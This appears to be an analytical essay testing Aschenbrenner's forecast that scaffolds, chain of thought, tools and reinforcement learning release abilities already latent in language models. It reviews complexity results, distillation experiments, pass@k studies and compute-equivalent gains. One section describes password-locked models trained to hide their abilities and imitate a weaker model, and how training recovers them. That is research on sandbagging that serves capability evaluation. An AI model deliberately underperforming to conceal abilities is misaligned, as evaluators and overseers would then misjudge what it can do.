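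The theorem covers graphs of any size, and its first part describes this scaffold. For a graph with *N* nodes, breadth-first search needs at most *N*² calls to the model and memory proportional to *N*. The second part concerns a model that receives the whole graph and must answer without a scaffold. If NL is not contained in TC0, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial size can answer correctly for every graph, even if it can first write a chain of thought whose length grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

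The first step of the proof is that a short chain of thought adds no power. There are only polynomially many possible chains (1,024 for two possible tokens and ten steps), and a circuit can check them all in parallel with two more layers of gates. So if the model could solve the path problem, the problem would be in TC0. The second step is that the path problem is complete for NL, which means a very simple circuit can translate any problem in NL into a question about a path. The nodes of the translated graph are the possible memory states of a machine, and its edges are the machine's legal moves. A solution in TC0 would therefore put all of NL in TC0, contrary to the assumption.

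Gai and colleagues call the assumption widely believed, but wide belief is weaker evidence than it once was. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that the exponential-time hypothesis is false, as Lance Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Researchers had derived many other hardness results from that hypothesis since 1999. Refuting the assumption about NL would also prove that L and NL are equal, because TC0 lies inside L and NL would then lie inside TC0. Whether L and NL are equal was still a major open question in *Path Isolation and Reachability in Surface-Embedded Graphs* (2026), from November. Anthropic's proof that month that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question, doesn't seem to help prove the assumption either. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it supplies no technique for separating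 the traditional classes.

Even if the assumption is true, the theorem gives no size at which a particular model starts to fail. A transformer could easily handle six nodes in one pass. It could also join short paths into longer ones, doubling the length it covers each time, so that twenty doublings cover a path of a million edges. Gai and colleagues cite a proof that transformers can solve the problem if their depth grows with the input. A deep model with enough width might therefore do well on graphs far larger than any it would be given in practice.

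### Training a model to work without the scaffold

Gai and colleagues also tested whether training could replace a scaffold. They recorded runs of a base model inside its scaffold (the teacher) and trained a student model on the transcripts. The student then worked without the scaffold.

They began with two small tasks. In one, the model had to produce strings of 64 correctly nested brackets of four kinds. The other was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target, here on a 5 × 5 grid with up to three walls. The base model and the student each had two layers and about 680,000 parameters. One scaffold, used for both tasks, estimated the model's chance of finishing correctly and tended to undo any step that lowered it. Another, for Sokoban only, ran A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a queue of positions and explores the most promising one first.

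Students that learned only from the transcripts did worse than the base model. Those that started from the base model's weights stayed close to its accuracy and well below the teacher's. Twenty times as many transcripts, longer training and different mixtures of puzzles made little difference.

Larger students narrowed the gap with their teachers. The researchers tried a dozen sizes of student, and on Sokoban the largest ones outperformed the teacher that used backtracking. With A*, the gap shrank from 65 percentage points to 13 as the students grew, but no student matched the teacher. The A* teacher's score is also a poor measure of what a model can do. The teacher solved 99% of the familiar puzzles, but A* can solve them without a model. The model only chose the two most promising moves at each position, which shortened the transcripts by about 36%.

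A simpler scaffold was easier for a student model to learn, though the evidence is thin. On the bracket task, the researchers replaced the backtracking rule with one that deletes the last four symbols after an error and has the model write them again. They report that a student of the same size matched this teacher's accuracy on familiar strings, but the base model was already right on 94.7% of those. On strings with different proportions of each bracket, the base model scored 65.0%, the best student trained on transcripts 68.0%, and the teacher, with a perfect error checker, 87.3%.

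A longer chain of thought had a much clearer effect. In this experiment, a three-layer model evaluated expressions with 20 operations in arithmetic modulo 11, where only the remainder after division by 11 counts. The researchers trained versions of the model to write the first *L* steps and then the answer. Versions that wrote few steps did far worse alone than inside a scaffold, which sampled 16 candidates for each next step and kept a correct one. The model's accuracy alone jumped between 18 and 19 steps, and with 19 or 20 steps it matched the scaffold. With 18 steps, the model still had to do two operations at once. The theorem doesn't rule out doing so, so the jump probably reflects what this small network had learned. The scaffold's checker also compared each candidate with the true solution, so the scaffold added information about the solution as well as computation.

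The experiment on competition mathematics had no checker. Gai and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, and arranged its calls in a tree. At the bottom the model wrote independent solutions, and at each higher level it read several solutions and wrote a new one. This tree of calls served as the teacher. With 85 calls per problem it solved 43.6%, compared with about 31% for a single attempt. A student of the same size, trained to write all the drafts and the final solution in one continuous response, leveled off near 36%. Training more of its parameters helped only a little. A student with 4 billion parameters overtook the teacher, but larger models are usually better at mathematics anyway, so this doesn't show that it had learned the teacher's procedure.

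The theorem doesn't explain most of these failures, although Gai and colleagues present it as a formal account of the gap. It covers only students with very short chains of thought, whereas the Sokoban students wrote out the whole search and the mathematics students wrote out every draft. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer of fixed depth can carry out such procedures if it has enough steps and the right weights. The failures more likely came from the students' small size and the difficulty of learning from the transcripts than from a limit on all models of fixed depth.

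The result may also depend on the training method. Gai and colleagues used only imitation, in which a student learns to reproduce the teacher's text. Reinforcement learning, which Aschenbrenner expected to teach models to plan and correct themselves, rewards success and leaves a student free to find another method. Gai and colleagues also cite a proof by Tsilivis and colleagues (2026) that a transformer can learn to do one kind of calculation in a single pass if training gradually removes its written steps. So even if a student fails to copy a scaffold from transcripts, another kind of training might still replace the scaffold.

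### What the scaffold adds

In the graph example, the model could already recognize an edge. The scaffold added many more rounds of computation, a memory, and the search procedure. If the assumption about NL holds, the weights did not already contain the ability to find paths in graphs of any size in one pass, so at least part of the gain came from what the scaffold added.

Aschenbrenner's forecast can still hold with such additions if they carry over to other tasks, as breadth-first search does. Breadth-first search takes a few lines of code, none of which refer to a particular graph. The same code can find a route through a maze or a series of moves in a puzzle, provided the nodes stand for positions and the edges for legal moves. An added procedure can therefore be as general as a released ability, and it need not be fitted to a benchmark. A language model may also have learned breadth-first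 search in pretraining and write the code itself. The procedure would then come from its weights, and only the computation and memory would come from outside.

The mathematics experiment is closest to what Aschenbrenner had in mind. Every draft came from the same weights, and nobody told the model which drafts were right, yet accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points. The model must have had some ability to write useful partial solutions and combine them, but using that ability took 85 calls. QED-Nano, a stronger 4-billion-parameter model for writing mathematical proofs, also needed many calls. It showed no clear gain from trees of five to seven calls on 300 problems, but it did gain from a tree of 40, whose transcripts ran to about 1.4 million tokens.

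Whether computation helps depends on its form. Gai and colleagues cite a result by Mirtaheri and colleagues (2026) on a problem about connections in a graph. Under a standard conjecture, one long chain of thought can solve the problem, but a majority vote among a great many short chains cannot. Many separate short attempts can't replace one long one when each step depends on the last.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves that two scaffolds using the same model can need very different numbers of calls, depending on how they handle memory. A scaffold that can't store an earlier result has to call the model to work it out again. The same theory also allows for a model that makes a wrong move before anything detects the error, which the graph theorem leaves out. If a model is wrong about one edge in 100, it has about an 87% chance of getting all 14 questions in the small example right.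 A graph of 1,000 nodes can require up to a million questions, and about 10,000 of those answers would be wrong. Even one false edge can create a path that doesn't exist.

Graphs and puzzles also have exact rules for what counts as a legal move. To plan a month of office work with a similar search, someone would have to define the possible states of a project and find a model that reliably judges individual moves. Complexity theory gives no estimate of how hard that would be.

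## Training experiments on whether abilities are released or taught

Training experiments give better evidence than complexity theory about which abilities pretraining has put into a model's weights, because complexity theory can only rule abilities out. If training on one or two examples makes a model good at something, the model probably had the ability already. To make this reasoning more exact, some researchers deliberately hide an ability in a model and measure how much training it takes to restore it. Others look for the smallest change to an ordinary model's weights that improves its performance. Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably.

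### Abilities hidden behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built models whose hidden abilities they knew in advance. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model, usually Pythia-1B, which has 1 billion parameters. They then tried to recover the hidden ability through further training, without using the password.

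The main tasks were writing code, solving competition problems from MATH, explaining what was wrong with code, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. On the tasks with long answers, one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Its answers are single letters, so each example carries less information and is easier to memorize.

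A single solved problem could only have switched the model from one learned behavior to the other. The recovery also extended beyond the kinds of problems demonstrated. Models trained on one subject or difficulty level in MATH did about as well on the rest as models trained on all of it. When the researchers had locked both coding and math, demonstrations of one restored the other, in many cases even when the two had different passwords. Recovery was less even across MMLU subjects, and demonstrations from a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the others.

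Poor demonstrations worked less well. Greenblatt and colleagues tried using answers from Llama-7B, an older model that was often wrong, as demonstrations. The locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below their hidden level, and more demonstrations of this quality didn't raise them to that level.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, only a way to tell good answers from bad. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems per round, then trained on its 64 best answers. This recovered most of the ability to write and criticize code. It did much worse on MATH, because a model imitating Pythia-1B almost never produced a correct solution to reward. When the locked model imitated a program that picks tokens at random, reinforcement learning recovered nothing. The password would still have brought out the ability in both cases, so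 a model can have an ability that reinforcement learning fails to recover.

It is less clear how closely an ability hidden on purpose resembles one that a model has never expressed. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to do each task well when given the password, so the models already had the full skill and a simple cue could bring it out. They acknowledge that naturally hidden abilities may depend on context in more complicated ways and may be less prominent in the model. The password lock was also fragile. On two of the four tasks, performance rose slightly even when they fine-tuned the model on the weak model's answers, which suggests that some of the recovery came from disrupting the lock. In a toy task with small networks, models locked from the beginning of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as those locked afterwards, though still not many.

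Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, made a lock that was harder to break. Better prompts could recover the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning could recover it on a coding task. The number of demonstrations a model needs therefore depends on the lock as well as on the hidden ability.

The password experiments show what happens when training releases a finished skill that was deliberately hidden, but not how many finished skills an ordinary model contains. Nobody trained GPT-4 to run a month-long project and then hid that ability, for example. The experiments are more useful for telling when a skill is missing. If a model still does badly after hundreds of good demonstrations, it probably doesn't have the skill in finished form, although it may have some of the parts.

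### How small a change is enough

*Quantifying Elicitation* starts from ordinary pretrained models in which nobody has hidden anything. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, to give its full title, reports experiments in which the researchers picked a few of a model's parameters at random, trained only those, and compared the result with training the whole model. Their measure is the share of the gap recovered:

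> (score after training a few parameters − original score) ÷ (score after training all parameters − original score)

If full training raises a model's score from 40% to 80% and partial training raises it to 60%, partial training has recovered half the gain. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gain, and training between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands recovered 95%. This held across several model families and sizes.

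We can apply the same test to these numbers as to multiplication above, and ask whether the information supplied could contain the method. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about as much as two lines of text, which leaves little room for a new skill. Ten thousand parameters hold 20 kilobytes, or several pages of text, enough to hold instructions for a simple skill. Recovering the first half of the gap is therefore much better evidence of release than recovering the rest.

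The smallest successful change comes from reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Training adjusted only 13 numbers, 26 bytes in total, which set how strongly to apply each of a fixed set of random changes to the model's weights. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. With 120 numbers, it reached 95%.

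Supervised training on worked solutions did much worse with updates of the same size, reaching 83% when it adjusted 13 numbers and 84% when it adjusted 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model learning from a written solution has to absorb the solution's wording and other details that don't matter. In reinforcement learning, the only useful signal is whether an attempt was right, which is at most one bit per attempt.

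Twenty-six bytes are too few to teach a model arithmetic, so this is strong evidence of release. But the model already solved three-quarters of the problems and had been through post-training, so the gain may have been mostly in reliability. On a group of harder math tests, training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion. Larger updates also tended to produce longer answers, so some of the improvement may have come from extra computation. Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters than Llama models, which Morris and colleagues think may be because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining.

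Counting parameters measures the space available for new information, not how much of it training used. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure of the information itself. Before the model trains on each example, they record how surprising it finds the correct answer, measured as the number of bits needed to encode that answer using the model's predictions. They add these up and subtract what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

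> EDL = (total bits for the *n* training answers, each measured before training on it) − *n* × (average bits per new answer after training)

An invented example shows how the measure separates the two cases. Suppose encoding an eight-digit product with a model at first takes the full 27 bits. The first example releases an ability the model already has, and each later product takes 1 bit. Over five examples the total is 27 + 4 = 31 bits. The finished model would need 5 bits for five new products, so the excess description length is 31 − 5 = 26 bits. Another model has to be taught with 1,000 examples, and the number of bits per product falls in a straight line from 27 to 1. The average is 14 bits, so the excess description length is 14,000 − 1,000 = 13,000 bits. Both models end up equally good, but the second took in 500 times as much information.

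*Bits That Count* reports this kind of difference in real models, using the measure on arithmetic, science questions and several other tasks. A few bits in a single example could often unlock a large fraction of a model's best performance, while teaching a model to the same level took orders of magnitude more bits. When researchers shuffled the labels at random, the measure fell close to zero, as it should when there is nothing to learn.

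In the most informative control, researchers chose a task that a model had to be taught, then first taught the model the underlying skill in another form, such as multiplication written with the usual operator. Donoway and colleagues report that teaching the model the original task then took 10 to 100 times less information. As in the password experiments, the model was known to have the skill, but here nobody had trained the model to hide it, so the result is a better guide than those experiments to abilities that pretraining leaves unused.

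The measure records only how much better a model predicts answers, so a model that has found a shortcut can get the same value as one that has learned the general method. Learning the required format can also look like the release of a skill, because both produce a quick improvement at the start, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. Their theory covers supervised fine-tuning and hasn't yet been extended to reinforcement learning.

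### Base models catching up over many attempts

In the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning, a model attempts a problem many times and a program checks each final answer. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the rest less likely. Nobody shows the model a solution, so any improvement has to start from an attempt the model made itself.

Researchers look for that starting point with pass@k, which credits a model if any of *k* attempts is correct. To estimate it, they make *n* attempts at each problem, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random choice of *k* attempts includes at least one of these:

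> pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If one of four attempts is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so pass@2 is 50%.

In a hypothetical test with two problems, a base model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 90% of its attempts and never solves B.

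| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 4 | 21% | 50% |
| 16 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | Nearly 100% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for anyone who wants a single answer, but it can solve only one of the two problems, both of which the base model could already solve.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in real models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on tests of math, programming and reasoning about images. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on other problems of the same kind. After 450 training steps, pass@1 had risen from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 had fallen from 69.1% to 63.9%.

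Yue and colleagues also compared which problems the models solved. On the 2024 AIME, an American high school math competition with 30 problems, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the base model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved. They concluded that the training added no new ways of reasoning and only made the model use its existing good ones more often.

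A comparison with distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, supports them. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, scored well above its base model across the range of *k*, so pass@k can detect when training teaches a model new abilities.

The claim that training narrows what a model can solve is less secure. In the experiment above, pass@256 had dropped by less than a point after 150 steps. On MATH-500, a set of easier problems, all six training algorithms the researchers compared left pass@256 slightly above the base model's. Their stronger claim, that every path of reasoning was already present in the base model, rests partly on a check, made on only two problems, that the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's solutions.

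### Lucky guesses

A large *k* also raises the scores of models that guess, as the random-digit program showed. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 1,024 random picks have about a 64% chance of including the right one. A base model might score as high with nonsense that happens to end in the correct number.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this and read the solutions to problems that the models rarely got right. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, after they removed problems that looked easy to guess, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Coding problems guard better against lucky guesses because it is nearly impossible to pass a full set of software tests by chance. The base models caught up with the trained models on those problems too.

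Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked reasoning on a larger scale. They counted an attempt as successful only if another language model judged all the steps to be correct as well as the answer. By this standard, a trained 32-billion-parameter model outperformed its base model at every *k* up to 1,024. They checked some of the judge's decisions by hand, but the result still depends on how well the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model, can recognize a valid argument.

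Their explanation of how training improves reasoning is closer to Yue's position than it first appears. Suppose a model reasons correctly in 20% of its attempts. Correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time, and faulty reasoning 10% of the time, so 26% of all attempts succeed. Correct reasoning succeeds more often than that average, so rewarding right answers also favors correct reasoning. Wen and colleagues prove this in general, but training can only favor correct reasoning if the model already produces it some of the time. The proof therefore describes how training can make an existing ability reliable.

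### Getting the gain without the training

If reinforcement learning only sharpens abilities the base model already has, a better way of sampling from that model might match its results. Karan and Du (2025) tested this with power sampling, which favors whole answers that the model gives a high probability. For example, if two answers have probabilities of 60% and 40%, raising both to the fourth power and rescaling them gives about 84% and 16%. They reported results on MATH-500 close to those of reinforcement learning, without additional training.

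In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on three base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Power sampling raised all three models' scores on MATH-500, but the gains were only 18% to 27% as large as those from reinforcement learning. It brought no consistent gain on AIME problems. It also worked poorly for long answers, and the share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%. These tests limited answers to 8,192 tokens, so a higher limit might change the result.

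Zhang and colleagues then looked for the source of the gain by replacing some of the base model's tokens with the trained model's. At each token, they compared the two models' preferred choices. Where these differed, they used the trained model's choice, and the base model generated the remaining tokens as usual. On 120 AIME problems, the base model solved 10.0% at the first attempt and the trained model 19.3%. The combination solved 18.4%, recovering about 90% of the gain, although only 4% of the tokens came from the trained model.

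The trained model usually began its answers with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin the same way raised its score to 13.2%, about a third of the full gain from training. The word contains no mathematics, so, like the greeting in Portuguese, it seems to have prompted the model to behave in a way it already could.

The remaining gain is harder to classify. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but the combined answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so it made roughly 250 decisions per answer. Using the base model's most likely token at the points of disagreement recovered only a small part of the benefit. Imitating the trained model's visible habits didn't help either. In one answer, the trained model added "Wait" after a sum, and the text went on to check for double counting. But inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule reduced accuracy to 4.5%. Training had apparently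 taught the model when to stop and check, among many other small choices of wording. The combined answers were also nearly twice as long as the base model's, so part of the gain may have come from more computation.

This fits Aschenbrenner's reply to Patel, because the trained model had learned some new habits but most of the mathematics in the combined answers came from the base model.

Shao and colleagues (2025) found that some Qwen models improved at math even when they were trained with a reward that had nothing to do with whether an answer was right. Such a reward can't carry information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from habits the model already had. The effect was much weaker in other model families, which is a reason not to generalize from Qwen, the family used in most of the experiments above.

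### Problems the base model never solves

Supporters of the teaching view point to longer and more varied training. In a project called ProRL, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer than usual and reported success on tasks that its base model had failed on every attempt. They suggested that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered only one field, such as math. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu and colleagues also acknowledged that the model had lost some of its reasoning capacity, as measured by pass@k.

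A base model that fails a problem many times in a row may still be able to solve it. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, it will fail 256 attempts in a row about 97% of the time. Training could make that rare success reliable without creating a solution from nothing. But a skill that appears once in 10,000 attempts is barely available in practice, and training that makes it reliable does much more than remove a restriction.

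*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that no reinforcement learning algorithm of this kind can make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. It describes an emerging view that reinforcement learning sharpens abilities where the model already succeeds and may produce new behavior near the limit of what it can do. The locked models that imitated random text faced the same obstacle even though they had the ability, because none of their attempts ever displayed it.

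A small amount of teaching can get training past this point. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at the edge of a model's ability and gives the model a teacher's guidance on a few of them. The guidance supplies new reasoning, and once some attempts succeed, ordinary reinforcement learning can strengthen it. The method raised pass@256 more consistently than reinforcement learning alone.

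For the 2024 forecast, the obstacle matters most in long projects. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time but can't correct mistakes. It will complete the task about once in 38,000 attempts. If only a finished project earns a reward, 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail and the model will learn nothing, even though it is good at every step. Developers can reward partial progress or build a series of easier tasks, but then the tasks and rewards supply some of what the model learns. The published experiments give little evidence of how much of this help would be needed, because they mostly used short problems with checkable answers and models of no more than 32 billion parameters.

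## Measured gains from time to think, tools and longer context

Several of the aids on Aschenbrenner's list leave the model's weights unchanged. When training improves a model, by contrast, the new weights may contain something the old ones lacked. Researchers can run the same model with and without a chain of thought, a tool or a longer prompt, and any difference in score must come from the aid or from how the model uses it. Testing many kinds of task shows how widely an aid helps, which matters as much to the unhobbling argument as the size of the gain.

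### Gains measured in training compute

The 5- to 30-fold range cited in *Situational Awareness* comes from a survey by Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, which introduced a common unit for gains on different benchmarks. They called it the compute-equivalent gain, and it takes four steps to calculate:

1. Measure how well a model with training compute C performs without the aid.
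2. Measure how well it performs with the aid.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that an unaided model would need to perform equally well.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Google trained all its PaLM models on the same amount of text, so their training compute is proportional to their size. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, chain of thought helped the 62-billion-parameter model more than moving up to the 540-billion-parameter model did. The larger model used about 9 times as much training compute (540 ÷ 62), so the compute-equivalent gain from chain of thought is about 9.

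Often no larger model scores close to the aided one, so the survey interpolates. For instance, a better way of checking solutions to math problems raised one score by 8 percentage points, while 200 times more pretraining compute had raised it by 20. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, the better checking is equivalent to increasing pretraining compute by a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8.

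| Type of aid | One of the larger gains | A smaller gain from the same type |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Over 20 on facts, math and dates, for a model trained to use five tools | None on translation, although one of the tools was a translator |
| Prompting | Over 26 on a set of language tasks, from adding solved examples | About 2 on two other benchmarks |
| Scaffolds | Over 10 on HumanEval's coding problems | No estimate for most, because a bare model can't do the tasks at all |
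| Choosing among solutions | Over 26 on math problems, from rating 100 candidates | About 6 on coding problems |
| Fine-tuning data | Over 3,900 on human preferences, from instruction training and RLHF | None on many language benchmarks |

The aids took little compute to develop. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining, though some aids increased the compute needed for each answer by a factor of 100 or more.

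The last column matters more here, because a larger base model is usually better at nearly everything, whereas a calculator helps a model with arithmetic. As Davidson and colleagues point out, a gain of 20 on arithmetic therefore doesn't make the smaller model a substitute for one trained with 20 times the compute. Their method also tends to give high estimates, because they generally kept the highest when several pairs of models gave different estimates for a benchmark, and because they relied on papers whose writers had reason to pick benchmarks on which their technique did well. The measure can also become extremely large when extra training barely helps. One fit gave a gain of 1.2 million, which Davidson and colleagues treated as a sign that the fit was wrong.

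Aschenbrenner reported the range correctly. Epoch AI's summary of *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* gives 5 to 20 under its headline and 5 to 30 in its results, but the estimates are so rough that the difference hardly matters. It matters more that his essay changed the summary's "relevant benchmarks" to "many benchmarks".

An appendix to the survey gives a much lower estimate for chain of thought. PaLM's largest model was trained on too little text for its size, which made it a weak baseline. When the researchers repeated the calculation with newer models and mostly non-mathematical tasks, the gain was 1.2-fold to 2-fold on seven of eight datasets. On the eighth, a math dataset, the larger unaided model did worse than the smaller one, so the method failed. Aschenbrenner's figure of more than tenfold for chain of thought is therefore about right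 for some math tests on models from 2022, but far too high for most of the other tasks in the appendix.

Nobody has established how such gains combine. Eli and Joel, who were working on risk assessment for SaferAI, tried to extend the survey into a trend over time. They concluded that the data were insufficient and that experiments combining several aids were a priority.

### One base model on agent tasks

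The METR scores that Aschenbrenner cited reflect the combined effect of several aids. METR (2024) tested agents on 195 tasks, such as repairing a server, building a simple web service and answering hard science questions, and largely separated the effects of those aids in its report.

| Version of GPT-4 | Score | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | Basic scaffold, with a demonstration in the prompt |
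| First release, March 2023 | About 20% (Aschenbrenner's figure) | OpenAI's post-training |
| June 2023 update | 30% | More post-training, same basic scaffold |
| June 2023 update, METR's full scaffold | 38% | New prompts, more tools, and a second model that picks the best of eight possible actions |

OpenAI's post-training therefore accounts for 25 of the 33 points. METR's improvements added the other 8, which was not statistically significant. METR took this as tentative evidence that an agent is hard to improve dramatically once its developer has trained it well, although METR still expected substantial room for improvement. Even METR's last step involved some training, since the model that picked the actions was trained on 8,947 human ratings.

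This supports the idea of a finished agent inside the base model less strongly than the essay suggests. OpenAI's training may have released skills or taught them, and we can't tell which from a success rate. The 5% may also be too low, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. If better prompts raised it, elicitation would explain more of the gain and training less, which would help Aschenbrenner's case. But METR included some groups of tasks only after a GPT-4 agent had succeeded at at least one of them, which probably exaggerates the differences between versions.

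The tasks came from 12 families, but question answering and reasoning made up 61% of the weight. The scores are averages over all 12, so they don't show how evenly the improvement was spread across families.

### Time to think

Chain of thought began as a prompting method. The broadest study of that method, *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), gathered 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers that had tested models both with written steps and with direct answers. On average, the written steps added 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words), 12.3 on math and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks combined, the average score rose from 56.1 to 56.8.

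"To CoT or not to CoT?" tested 14 models on 20 datasets, comparing direct answers with answers given after step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning raised scores by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, but brought little or no gain on questions about common sense or on reading comprehension. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, as much as 95% of the improvement came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response.

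Sprague and colleagues then split the math and logic problems into two stages, turning the question into a formal plan and carrying out the plan. Written steps helped mostly with the second stage. A symbolic solver, a program that solves equations or logical formulas exactly, did even better at that stage. So the models could often set up a problem they couldn't calculate in a single pass. The planning came from the weights and the written steps supplied computation, which is consistent with the theory of fixed-depth networks.

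Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, and more kinds of task now benefit. In 2025 Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* put the compute-equivalent gain of early reasoning models at about 10, with a range from 1 to 100. Only about 10% of the benchmarks in its collection showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 points. Benchmarks for creative fiction and for guessing where a photo was taken were among those that barely improved. Epoch AI warned that its sample might make the benefit look broader than it is, because benchmarks tend to have short answers that are easy to check, which is where training in reasoning works best.

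A reasoning model has had extra training as well as extra time to think, so comparing it with its predecessor doesn't isolate the effect of the extra time. Some recent models have a thinking mode that users can turn off, which allows a cleaner test, and the results are inconsistent. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) reports that thinking helped in 12 of 14 comparisons on distinguishing fine-grained emotions, but had mixed results on simpler judgments of sentiment. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, thinking made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognizing palindromes. It made practically no difference to Gemma4-31B on four tasks that the model had nearly mastered.

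Research on emotional support shows why it matters to test the same model with thinking on and off. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) first concluded that reasoning made emotional support worse, based on comparing reasoning models with different chat models. It withdrew the claim after 11 comparisons within the same model showed no effect. The same caution applies to *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which compared separate reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same series on understanding what other people think and feel. The reasoning models were clearly ahead on one benchmark and behind in every pairing on another.

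Extra time also does little for a model that hasn't learned to use it. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that thinking mode raised Qwen3's accuracy by about 5 points at judging which research ideas would succeed. Llama 3.1 was only told to reason first, and its accuracy fell from 30% to 27%. These results fit Aschenbrenner's footnote about a new kind of training better than his suggestion that models merely lacked the opportunity to think.

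A small effect in *Post-Reasoning* (2026) looks more like the release of existing ability. When the prompt told the model to answer first and justify its answer afterwards, accuracy on three benchmarks was 1.5 to 3.3 points higher than when the prompt asked for a summary after the answer. Writing the justification could not have added computation to the answer, because the model had already given it.

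### Exchanging thinking for training

Aschenbrenner expected far more from time to think than any of these studies measured. He guessed that moving from hundreds of tokens to millions might be worth three orders of magnitude of pretraining, based on Jones (2021), *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex on boards of up to 9 × 9 cells, then varied how many positions some of them could examine before each move. On the largest board, ten times more training replaced about 15 times more search, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude of search for each order of magnitude of training (log₁₀ 15 ≈ 1.18).

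Jones varied the search from 1 position to 512, which is 2.7 orders of magnitude. At 1.2 orders of magnitude of search to one of training, that range would be equivalent to about 2.3 orders of magnitude of training. Aschenbrenner applied the ratio to four orders of magnitude, well beyond the range Jones tested. Each network's performance also followed an S-shaped curve as its search grew, so further search eventually helped less and less.

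AlphaCode, a DeepMind language model that writes programs, allows a rough check. According to figures in the survey by Davidson and colleagues, a small version that generated a million candidate programs per problem outperformed a version with 100 times its training compute that generated a thousand. Generating 1,000 times as many programs therefore at least matched the benefit of 100 times the training compute, which means that each tenfold increase in training could be replaced by at most 1.5 orders of magnitude more attempts. This is close to the Hex result, perhaps because AlphaCode could also reject bad options reliably, by running every program on example tests that came with the problem.

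Extra thinking replaced less training compute in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which answers mathematical and scientific questions without any such tests. Its extended thinking mode produced 10 to 20 times more tokens. Epoch AI attributed about half of the improvement over the previous model to the longer thinking and half to training. If the whole improvement was equivalent to 10 times more training compute, the share from thinking was equivalent to about 3 times more (the square root of 10). The Hex ratio predicts 7 to 12 times more.

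On these numbers, it takes 100 to about 400 times more thinking to match a tenfold increase in training compute. Aschenbrenner's 10,000-fold increase in thinking would then be equivalent to 35 to 100 times more training compute, compared with his estimate of 1,000 times. That would still be a large gain, but Epoch AI's estimate of the total could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and applying any ratio across a 10,000-fold increase is guesswork. The study of research ideas found that GPT-5 kept improving as its thinking budget grew, but by smaller amounts each time.

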